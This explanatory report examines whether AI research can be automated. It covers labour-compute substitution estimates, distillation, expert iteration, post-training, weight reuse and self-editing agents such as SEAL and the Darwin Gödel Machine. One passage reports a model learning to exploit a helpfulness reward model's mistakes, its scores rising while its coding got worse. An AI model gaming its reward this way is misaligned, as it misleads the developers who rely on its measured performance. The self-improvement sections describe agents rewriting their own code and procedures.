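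The table shows how much research effort grows when labour increases and compute stays fixed. The figures are calculated from Whitfill and Wu's formula for *F*, with equal weight on labour and compute.

| σ | Research effort with twice the labour | Research effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however many AI researchers a developer runs. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if φ were above 1. But with φ above 1, even a constant number of human researchers would make faster and faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the condition for unlimited acceleration is much easier to meet, because φ and λ only have to add up to more than 1.

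### One dataset, two opposite answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job listings, and compute prices from chip rental rates. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

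The baseline analysis of these data measures research compute in operations. It gave a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The other analysis counts how many experiments as large as a frontier training run the company could carry out, and it gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more frontier-size experiments.

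The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose a company keeps the same number of researchers while compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and its research compute and frontier runs both grow 1,000-fold. In the baseline version, compute per researcher grew 1,000-fold in response to a tenfold fall in price, so σ is 3. In the frontier version, each experiment became 100 times as expensive, because it needs 1,000 times the compute at a tenth of the price. The company still ran the same number of experiments per researcher, so σ is 0.

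Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Data or method | σ, baseline version | σ, frontier version |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for confounding | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But with different compute prices, the baseline estimate falls slightly below 1, which would make labour and compute weak complements. Neither this estimate nor the one for 2020 onwards is clearly different from 1, so the evidence for easy substitution is weaker than the main estimate suggests.

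The frontier version has a more serious weakness. It assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute, which implies that the number of frontier-size experiments never changed. The exact fraction doesn't matter, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the fraction changed over time. The Olmo models suggest that it can change a lot, since development took a much larger share of compute in the latest version.

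The baseline also has a problem, because including the size of frontier runs in the analysis lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero. If that size made no difference to research, σ should have stayed the same.

### Why better algorithms may not provide more experiments

More efficient algorithms might seem to solve the problem, since they get more out of every chip. In the frontier version of the model, they don't. The number of useful experiments is

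*E* = *x* × research compute / training compute

where *x* allows for extrapolation. If an experiment with a thousandth of the compute is as informative as a full-size one, *x* is 1,000.

Suppose a developer uses 10% of its compute for the final training run and 90% for experiments, which is enough for nine full-size experiments. A new algorithm then doubles the effective compute of every run. The final model improves, but testing ideas for it now takes experiments with twice the effective compute too, so the developer can still run only nine.

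It could instead use the gain to halve the compute for the final run. That would leave enough for 19 experiments of the new size, but the resulting model would be no better than the old algorithm could have produced.

Extrapolation gives a one-time increase in the number of experiments a developer can run. With an *x* of 1,000, the developer can run 9,000 small tests instead of nine large ones. If *x* stays at 1,000 while the number of AI researchers rises from thousands to millions, they still have to share those 9,000 tests. Progress would continue, but the additional researchers would add very little to it. For the number of tests to keep pace with the number of researchers, *x* would have to keep rising.

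### Ways around the limit

Chan and colleagues list several ways to avoid this limit besides better extrapolation. Software could reduce the compute that experiments need. By the formula above, this helps only if that compute falls faster than the compute needed for final runs, for example because researchers learn to stop unpromising trials early. Developers could also move towards methods that need less compute, or find improvements that need no training experiments. For instance, a program that performs the same arithmetic faster needs only a check that its outputs haven't changed.

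These are plausible routes, but nobody has shown that they could keep pace with a rapidly growing AI workforce. Chan and colleagues conclude that settling the question requires more data. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill had reached a similar view in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates of σ inconclusive.

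One proposal is that AI companies give research teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and compute. Using AI agents instead of people would make this cheaper. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still.

The survey would probably reveal little, because managers are unlikely to be able to judge the small difference that σ makes when labour doubles. As the table of research effort shows, doubling labour raises effort by a factor of 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and 1.47 if σ is 2.58. With 100 times the labour, the factors are 1.98 and 35. An experiment could increase labour that much with teams of AI agents, but not with human teams.

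Companies are already making changes of this size, though not in a controlled way. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI's models and chips were changing at the same time, so its overall progress doesn't show how much the extra AI labour contributed.

### An experiment that could decide the question

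A more decisive test would also vary the size of the model that the research is meant to improve. Each team of AI agents would look for the training recipe that gives the lowest loss at a particular size, and the organisers would then train a model of that size with the team's recipe. The teams would differ in three ways:

| What varies | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour | 1 unit | 100 units |
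| Compute for experiments | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |
| Final training run | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |

The organisers would convert each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain and compare teams that had the same compute for experiments. If extra labour helped about as much with the large model as with the small one, experiments wouldn't need to grow along with final runs. If it helped much less with the large model, the frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model would be more accurate. Results from the teams with more compute for experiments would show whether more compute restored the value of the extra labour.

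With five teams for each of the eight combinations, the experiments and final runs would take about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, plus the compute to run the agents. That is slightly more than Beam's pretraining used and about 1% of Grok 3's training compute, so a leading developer could run them. But the larger final runs would still each use only about 1/3,500 as much compute as Grok 3's training. The divergence between Kaplan's and Chinchilla's recipes appeared only beyond the range that Kaplan's group had tested, so a reassuring result would need to be repeated at larger sizes.

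## Distillation: training a model on another model's outputs

A developer with a capable model can use its outputs to train another model, a method called distillation. The existing model is the teacher and the new one is the student, which is usually smaller and cheaper to run.

### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pretraining, each example has one right answer, the token that came next. If the text reads "she poured the coffee into a mug", only "mug" counts as correct. A teacher gives a probability for every possible token, perhaps 60% for "mug", 35% for "cup" and almost nothing for "carrot". The student learns that "cup" would also have been a good answer, so it gets more information from each example.

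The standard form of the method comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who built on earlier work that compressed groups of models into one. A network first calculates a score *z* for each possible answer and then converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together, so the student can learn more from the unlikely answers. Scores of 6, 3 and 0 become 95%, 4.7% and 0.2% at a temperature of 1, but 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 3. The student then minimises this loss:

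loss = (1 − λ) × *L* − λ*T*² × Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

*L* is the ordinary error on the correct answers, and *p* and *q* are the teacher's and student's probabilities, both at temperature *T*. The second term is smallest when *p* and *q* match. λ sets how much weight the teacher gets, and *T*² keeps the two terms in balance when the temperature changes.

Hinton and colleagues tested how much distillation reduces the data needed to train a speech recognition network. A network trained on 3% of the data with ordinary labels classified 44.5% of short stretches of sound correctly. When trained on a teacher's probabilities for the same 3%, it reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% of a network trained on all the data. But the teacher had itself trained on all the data, so only the student needed less.

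### When distillation saves compute

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out when distillation beats ordinary pretraining for the same compute. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. The total compute is roughly

6*N*ₛ*D*ₛ + 2*N*ₜ*D*ₛ + 6*N*ₜ*D*ₜ

where *N* and *D* are again the numbers of weights and training tokens, and the subscripts stand for student and teacher. The three terms are the compute for training the student, running the teacher on the student's data, and training the teacher. For a student with 1 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, and a teacher with 10 billion weights and 200 billion tokens, they come to 0.6, 2 and 12 × 10²¹ FLOP. Running the teacher takes more than three times as much compute as training the student, and training the teacher takes 20 times as much.

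| Compute counted | Does distillation beat ordinary training? |
|---|---|
| Training the student | Yes, up to a limit that rises with the student's size |
| Training the student and running the teacher | Often, but not for reaching the lowest possible loss |
| Any total that includes training the teacher | No |

A developer that wants a single small model and has no teacher should train it without distillation. Distillation can save compute if the teacher already exists or will train many students. Leading developers usually have a teacher already, because they can use their previous models.

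The most capable teacher isn't always the best choice. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher eventually makes a small student worse, because the student can no longer imitate it closely.

The size of the saving is less clear. In an appendix, the paper gives examples in which distillation needs about three quarters of the usual compute for a student with 500 million weights and half for one with 10 billion. The paper labels these figures as including the teacher's training, but that would contradict its main result, so the figures more plausibly leave it out. The experiments measured loss on web text, and most of the models scored close to chance on a test of school mathematics.

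### Reasoning models

A simpler form of distillation, which uses the teacher's text and not its probabilities, has worked well for reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a reasoning model with about 660 billion weights, then fine-tuned six smaller open models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights, on 800,000 examples produced in the process.

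*Scale or Reason?* (2025) collects two comparisons between distillation and reinforcement learning on small models. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 71.6 across several benchmarks, while a counterpart trained only by reinforcement learning averaged 58.5. In a similar comparison by Mistral, the distilled model scored 60.7 and the other scored 58.9. Distillation scored higher in both, by about 13 points in the first comparison and about 2 in the second.

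A student trained only on its teacher's text has a weakness. If it makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it ends up in a situation that its training didn't cover, and further errors follow. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the attempts while the teacher scores every token. The loss is the average, over tokens the student wrote, of

log *q*(token) − log *p*(token)

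If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gave it 1%, the penalty is log 50, or about 3.9, and it falls to zero when the two probabilities match. Reinforcement learning typically gives one score for an entire attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long, so it provides much less information about where the attempt went wrong.

Two sources report the largest measured savings. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), an article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, repeats that comparison and adds its own experiments. A later paper, *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), tests a variant of the method. All scores in the table are from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

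| Experiment | On-policy distillation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 74.4% with 1,800 chip-hours | 67.6% with 17,920 chip-hours of reinforcement learning |
| Thinking Machines Lab, raising a score from 60% to 70% | 9 to 30 times less compute | More fine-tuning on a teacher's text (extrapolated) |
| Thinking Machines Lab, matching a model trained by reinforcement learning | Under 10 steps | 70 steps of reinforcement learning |
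| 2026 variant, 1.7-billion-weight student | Above 41% after 150 updates | 35% after 240 updates of reinforcement learning |

None of these figures includes the compute used to train the teacher. In the third experiment, the teacher had to complete 70 steps of reinforcement learning before a student could copy it. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for good strategies, and that distillation is a shortcut to learning a strategy once it has been found. If so, distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to teach a strategy to another model, but not the compute needed to discover it.

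Developers have also begun to use distillation to combine several models. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V4 trained a separate specialist in each field by reinforcement learning, then distilled all the specialists into one model. Nvidia used more than ten such specialists as teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Developers usually do this because skills gained in one stage of reinforcement learning tend to fade during the next.

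Distilling several specialist models into one could also shorten a generation. If five fields each need two weeks of reinforcement learning, training one model on them in turn takes ten weeks. Five specialist models could instead train at the same time and finish in two weeks, plus the time for distillation. The developer would need about five times as many chips during those two weeks.

### Effects on the research cycle

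Distillation can help automated research even when the student is slightly worse than its teacher, most directly because the student takes less compute to run. The largest Qwen3 teacher uses 22 billion weights for each token and one of its students uses 3 billion, so the same compute produces about seven times as many tokens. If the student could do the same research, the developer would have about seven times as much AI labour. Whitfill and Wu's formula implies that, with compute for experiments unchanged, research effort would then grow by a factor of 1.75 if σ is 0.5 and about 3.5 if σ is 2.58. The developer could instead keep the same number of AI researchers and run experiments on most of the chips they had occupied.

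Reinforcement learning also goes faster when each attempt takes less time. Small models generate tokens faster, and distillation can teach a model to use fewer of them. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a student learned its teacher's shorter reasoning without losing performance. Suppose a model spends six hours of an eight-hour attempt generating tokens and two waiting for programs to run. Halving the generation time cuts the attempt to five hours, so 1,000 synchronous updates take 208 days instead of 333.

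That gain goes to the small model, but the developer may want a better large one. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the difference between a small model before and after reinforcement learning to train a larger one. Each training step took 1,043 seconds, compared with 868 for ordinary on-policy distillation, and in both, most of that time went to generating the student's attempts. Generating attempts therefore still slows on-policy distillation, although the method needs fewer steps and can use unfinished attempts.

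Students can also serve as test models. To stop its reasoning model from mixing languages, DeepSeek tested on a distilled model with 7 billion weights a reward for using one language. The reward kept the language consistent but made coding slightly worse. Such tests work well for changes to post-training but are less useful for judging a pretraining method, because much of a distilled model's ability comes from the teacher rather than its own pretraining.

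### Why students tend to stop at their teacher's level

A student that matches its teacher perfectly is no better than the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that students larger than their teachers could reach a lower loss than the teachers did, but only when trained on limited data. With enough tokens, the student's loss rose back towards the teacher's.

In exceptional cases, a student beats its teacher on a narrow task. In the 2026 experiments with a variant of on-policy distillation, a student with 0.6 billion weights beat its 8-billion-weight teacher on a set of logic puzzles, of which the teacher had solved 64.5%. Ordinary on-policy distillation collapsed partway through the same task and stayed below the teacher. A model distilled from several specialists may also be better overall than any one of them, even if it doesn't beat each specialist in its own field.

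Training a model on its own answers doesn't help either. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned a model on its own unfiltered outputs, and the model got worse at following instructions.

An older model could still help to start its successor's training. Distillation is more efficient early on and ordinary training is better later, so Busbridge and colleagues suggest starting with distillation and then switching, though they left this to future work. If this works at frontier scale, it would shorten part of pretraining, but the successor would still need ordinary training to surpass its teacher.

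### Searching for better answers to learn from

The main reply to this limit is that a model given more time can act as its own teacher. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, worked this way. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search looked further ahead to find better ones. Training then made the network more likely to suggest the moves the search had chosen. The next search started with a stronger network and could find even better moves. Researchers call the general method expert iteration.

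A developer can do much the same with a language model. The model makes many attempts at each problem, a check removes the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. The developer then repeats the process with the improved model.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early version of its reasoning model, solved 77.9% of the problems on AIME 2024 in a single attempt. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised this to 86.7%. If training could make the model give those answers on the first attempt, the next round of attempts would start from a higher single-attempt score.

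DeepSeek went through part of this loop to make the final R1 model. It trained a model by reinforcement learning, selected some of its answers, fine-tuned the original pretrained model on those answers and other data, and applied reinforcement learning again. The runs for R1-Zero and R1 took about 278 hours on 512 chips, or less than 12 days. A cycle that reuses pretrained weights can therefore be much shorter than a three-month training run.

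### What the loop needs and where it stalls

AlphaZero's games had exact rules, so the program always knew who had won. Most other tasks lack such a perfect check, and small errors matter more as problems get harder. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones:

| Share of attempts that are right | Right answers accepted per 1,000 attempts | Wrong answers accepted | Share of training data that is wrong |
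|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 5% | 50 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 1% | 10 | 49.5 | 83% |

The Qwen team partly avoided this difficulty in Qwen3 by removing reasoning problems whose answers were hard to verify. They then discarded solutions that were wrong, repetitive or apparently guessed. This filtering works for mathematics and code but leaves out much of what researchers do.

A developer can train a reward model to score answers that can't be checked exactly, but the model trained on those scores may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. DeepSeek saw this with a reward model for helpfulness, whose scores kept rising while the trained model's performance in programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning.

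The loop also stalls when the model almost never succeeds. A model that gets one attempt in 20 right has a 96% chance of finding at least one right answer in 64 attempts. At one in 10,000, that chance falls to 0.6%, and the model needs about 6,900 attempts to raise it to 50%. Making more attempts soon takes too much compute, but longer thinking or easier practice problems may raise the success rate.

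In AI research, checking an idea may itself be slow. If small experiments can't show whether a new pretraining method works at large scale, a loop that learns from the large-scale results has to wait for large training runs and pay for their compute.

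## Improving a model without training a new one from scratch

A developer can often improve an AI system without starting again from random weights. The developer can keep a pretrained model and change its instructions, the software that runs it, or its weights. The quickest of these changes take seconds, and the slowest take about a month.

### From new prompts to continued pretraining

The quickest changes are to the prompts and the rest of the scaffold, and they don't alter the model's weights. For example, a developer or an AI agent can rewrite the instructions, add a tool, or have the model draft several answers and choose one.

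Improvements in runtime efficiency let the same model do more work per chip. Quantization, for example, stores each weight with fewer digits, so chips have less data to move.

Fine-tuning is the quickest way to change the weights. LoRA, a version that needs less compute, freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to update and test a model with 7 billion weights in under a minute.

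Further reinforcement learning takes days or weeks. In continued pretraining, the model goes back to predicting text, usually from a field where it is weak. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) discusses Minerva, a version of the language model PaLM trained for a further 29 days on scientific papers. The paper classes this as fine-tuning, but its length makes it closer to continued pretraining.

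| Change | Time to make it | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and scaffold | Seconds (Ord) | No training, but often more for each task |
| Runtime efficiency | Until the new software or compressed weights are ready | Usually little, and less for each task afterwards |
| Fine-tuning | 30 to 45 seconds for a very small update, including a test (Zweiger and colleagues) | Typically under 1% of pretraining in 2023 (Davidson and colleagues) |
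| Further reinforcement learning | Under 12 days for DeepSeek's R1 models, about four weeks for Beam | More than twice the chip-hours of pretraining for Beam |
| Continued pretraining | 29 days for Minerva | About 10% of pretraining for Minerva (Davidson and colleagues) |

### Measuring the gains in training compute

Davidson and colleagues compared improvements that affect different abilities by converting them all into compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise the model's score as much as the improvement does. Gundlach and colleagues later applied compute-equivalent gain to training methods.

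One group had a model write 100 answers to each mathematics problem and trained a second model, called a verifier, to pick the best. A model with 6 billion weights and a verifier beat one with 175 billion weights and no verifier. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so adding the verifier improved results more than that 26-fold increase in training compute did.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Compute per task |
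|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible solutions | Over 10 on coding | None | About 80 times |
| Verifier | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
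| Minerva's training on scientific papers | About 5 on science, over 67 on harder mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT's training on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the improvements Davidson and colleagues studied had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. They took their data from other papers and have little confidence in any single figure. A large gain can also mean that extra pretraining hardly helps with the task. When they fitted a simple curve to Minerva's results, they estimated a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics test from its training combined with a vote among its answers. They describe some of these fitted figures as implausibly high.

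The last column of the table matters for automated research because if a scaffold uses 80 times as much compute per task, the same chips can complete only an eightieth as many tasks. The extra compute may be worthwhile if the scaffold lets AI researchers do something they previously couldn't, but it makes little sense for work they could already do.

### Post-training is no longer cheap

Post-training took little compute in 2023, which was a large part of its appeal, but it now takes far more. Epoch AI estimated that post-training o1, o3 and their smaller versions took up to 30% of the original training compute, and Beam's reinforcement learning used more chip-hours than its pretraining. Beam's gap was probably smaller when measured in operations, since chips tend to do less arithmetic per hour when generating attempts.

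Reusing a pretrained model therefore saves less time than it once did. If Reflection had started with Beam's pretrained weights, it would have saved 22 of the 54 training days.

More post-training also brings diminishing returns, because pass rates approach a ceiling like the one Khatri and colleagues measured, and only a better training recipe can raise it. A developer can therefore keep improving one base model as long as it keeps finding better methods or practice tasks, but not just by training longer.

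### OpenAI Five and the cost of keeping old weights

A new network design usually requires training a new model, but developers can sometimes carry the old weights over. OpenAI did this repeatedly with OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the developers altered the network and added more of the game's features during the project, while the game's publisher released new versions. Restarting training every two weeks or so would have taken too long, so the developers adapted the existing weights to each new design, a process they called surgery.

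After surgery, the new network should initially behave just like the old one:

new network(*o*) = old network(*o*) for every observation *o*

For example, a developer can add an input whose connections all have a weight of zero. The input has no effect at first, but the model can learn to use it with further training. After some of OpenAI's changes, the new model could only approximately match the old one's behavior.

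OpenAI Five went through more than twenty "surgeries", changes to the model or its environment that preserved what it had already learned, in ten months. Restarts and returns to earlier versions took up much of that period, leaving 180 days of training. Eight days before the match against the champions, the developers moved the system to a new version of the game. They could not have done this if they had needed to train from scratch.

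Berner and colleagues then tested how much reusing old weights had held them back by training a second system, Rerun, from random weights with the final design throughout. Rerun needed about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of OpenAI Five's 6.7 × 10²², and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. They report that its training took two months, although the start and end dates they give are less than four weeks apart.

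Rerun was still improving when its training stopped, whereas OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower level of skill. One possible explanation is that a network trained on an earlier version of the game keeps some behaviour that further training doesn't fully remove. But the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because OpenAI Five's training also included experiments with its settings, and Rerun's didn't. It also covers only one pair of runs, using a network of 159 million weights that learned by playing against itself, so large language models may behave differently.

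Reusing weights worked well while OpenAI Five's design was still changing, and training from scratch became worthwhile once the design had settled. Berner and colleagues estimate that training a new model after each of twenty surgeries would have taken 40 months, whereas the work on OpenAI Five took ten. Rerun needed fewer resources, but it relied on the design that came out of those ten months.

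AI researchers could do the same, using an improved old model to find a better design and then training a successor with that design. The successor would still take a full training run. Surgery also requires a new network that can reproduce the old one's behaviour, so it suits adding inputs and widening layers better than switching to a different kind of network. For such a switch, distillation might transfer some of the old model's abilities.

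### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

Zweiger and colleagues built SEAL to teach a language model to produce its own fine-tuning data. In one experiment, the model read a short passage and listed facts that followed from it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the list, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. The model wrote five lists for each of 50 passages, and the researchers trained it to write lists more like the best one for each passage. They did this twice, with new passages the second time.

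| Material used for fine-tuning | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own list, before SEAL training | 39.7% |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's own list, after SEAL training | 47.0% |

Learning a passage took less than a minute, but learning to write good lists took much longer. The researchers tested each list three times, for a total of 750 updates and tests per round. Each update and test took 30 to 45 seconds, so running them one after another on two chips would take six to nine hours per round.

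In the other experiment, SEAL chose the training settings and how to vary the examples for visual puzzles. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5% after two to three hours of reinforcement learning on one chip. But the test had only eight puzzles, all chosen because a hand-designed set-up could solve them.

These gains are narrower than they appear from the scores. The model could already understand the passages when they were in its prompt, so the first experiment improved its memory rather than its reasoning. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. Zweiger and colleagues did not specifically try to prevent this, so better methods might help. But a model that improved itself this way thousands of times would have to keep what it had already learned.

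A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), defines self-edits to include any program that improves the system's weights or scaffold. Its experiments, like SEAL's, cover only training data and settings, because arbitrary edits are hard to construct and evaluate.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that edits its own code

The Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. Its system edits the code around a language model, including the tools and prompts, while the model's weights stay fixed.

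The system keeps an archive of agents, initially just one. At each step, it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. Another language model reads records of the agent's failures and suggests an improvement, which the agent adds to its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive. Only about half of the new versions passed this check in the main experiment.

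After 80 steps, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. The improvements it had acquired included a more precise way of editing files, and making several attempts before choosing one. Zhang and colleagues also tried disabling parts of the system:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, a test in several programming languages |
|---|---|---|
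| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row best shows how much the feedback loop contributed. The SWE-bench score rose by 19 points even when improved agents had no part in making further improvements, and by another 11 when they did. The feedback therefore helped, but most of the gain came from trying many changes and keeping the good ones.

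A SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues call the cost of using the language models significant. The run produced a new agent every 4.2 hours on average. Because two ran at a time, each agent took about 8.4 hours to produce and test.

Later systems allow more kinds of edits or make them sooner. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses which agents to modify with a measure based on all their descendants. It also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its own tools while working on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine has fixed rules for choosing agents and maintaining its archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the 2026 system Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

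### Testing takes longer than editing

Even an edit made in seconds needs testing. To save compute, Zhang and colleagues first tested each SWE-bench agent on 10 tasks. Agents that could still edit code went on to 50 more, and the most promising then attempted another 140. Small tests are quick but imprecise. The table shows the standard error for an agent that solves half of all tasks, assuming that task results are independent.

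| Tasks attempted | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 16 percentage points |
| 60 | 6.5 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points |

A test with 60 tasks can detect a large improvement but not a two-point improvement. To detect a two-point improvement reliably, a developer might need about 5,000 tasks for each version, or somewhat fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. A system that makes hundreds of small edits without adequate tests will keep many that do nothing or cause harm.

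Choosing the highest score also favours lucky agents. The best agent beat the starting agent by 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but by 16.5 points on the full test, where it scored 30.7% and the starting agent scored 14.2%. Some of the difference may come from which tasks were in the smaller set, but developers generally need fresh tasks to measure how much an agent has really improved.

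With enough chips, all the test tasks can run at once, but the test still lasts as long as the slowest task. If each cycle takes eight hours and every edit builds on the last, an agent can go through about 1,100 cycles a year, compared with four generations a year for three-month training runs. However, an edit meant to improve week-long research projects may need a week of testing, because a shorter test might miss the effects that matter. That would limit the agent to 52 cycles a year.

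### Getting more research from the same chips

More efficient software can add research labour without making the model more capable. If a developer's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers and a software change cuts the compute for each task by 20%, the same chips can run 12,500. The developer needs to check that quality hasn't fallen but doesn't need to train a successor.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates this kind of progress from growth in the share of research tasks that AI can do. The supply of AI labour is

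*X* = *νZ*

where *Z* is the compute for running AI researchers and *ν* is the work they do per unit of compute. With *Z* fixed, doubling *ν* doubles the AI labour. Total research output is then

*R* = [*α*^(1/σ) × *X*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−*α*)^(1/σ) × *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*L* is human labour, *α* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. The formula applies as long as there is enough AI labour for the automated tasks. Otherwise, humans help with those too, and output is *L* + *X*.

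The table applies the formula with Tadepalli's main value for σ, 0.61. Human researchers working alone would produce an output of 1.

| AI labour (human labour = 1) | Output if AI can do half the tasks | Output if AI can do 90% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | About 370 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, increasing AI labour from 10 to 100 raises output by just over a quarter, because humans can't keep up with the other half. If AI can do 90%, the same increase raises output sixfold. Lower running costs are therefore most useful once AI can do nearly all the work. A better scaffold might extend what an existing model can do, but progress may eventually require a more capable model.

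Tadepalli also asks whether efficiency can sustain its own growth. In his central estimate, efficiency doubles 1.07 times when cumulative research effort doubles, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. For progress to keep accelerating, this number must exceed 1 and AI must also take over new tasks fast enough. His central estimate of how fast AI takes over tasks is well above the required rate.

This doesn't show that a developer could sustain the loop with one model. Tadepalli's main evidence on efficiency is the decline in compute needed to reach a fixed score on a science test, which he takes from work based on the prices of open models. Those prices cover different models, so part of the decline comes from training better small models. Two of the other estimates he draws on come from language-model pretraining, and another from computer vision. Gains from faster software and quantization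 alone would be smaller. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so extra AI researchers might run out of experiments to run, as in the frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis.

### How far can one base model go?

Better scaffolds can sometimes make up for an older model. Zhang and colleagues tested this by putting other models into the best scaffolds their system had found:

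| Test | Model | Original scaffold | Improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the newer Claude model did no better than the older one until it had the improved scaffold. On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with either Claude model helped more than improving the scaffold, and improving the scaffold as well added only about one point. Zhang and colleagues take the results as evidence that the scaffold improvements carry over to other models, but the Polyglot results suggest that some of the improvements mainly corrected weaknesses of o3-mini.

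Developers can also combine scaffolds with further training, and each improvement may make others more useful. Forethought suggests that AI progress could accelerate very fast without retraining from scratch if the gains from post-training and runtime efficiency are large enough. Chan and colleagues list repeated post-training of one model as a possible way around long training runs, but consider it unclear how far this can go. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues couldn't tell how much improvements would add up to when combined, or how their value would change as models grew.

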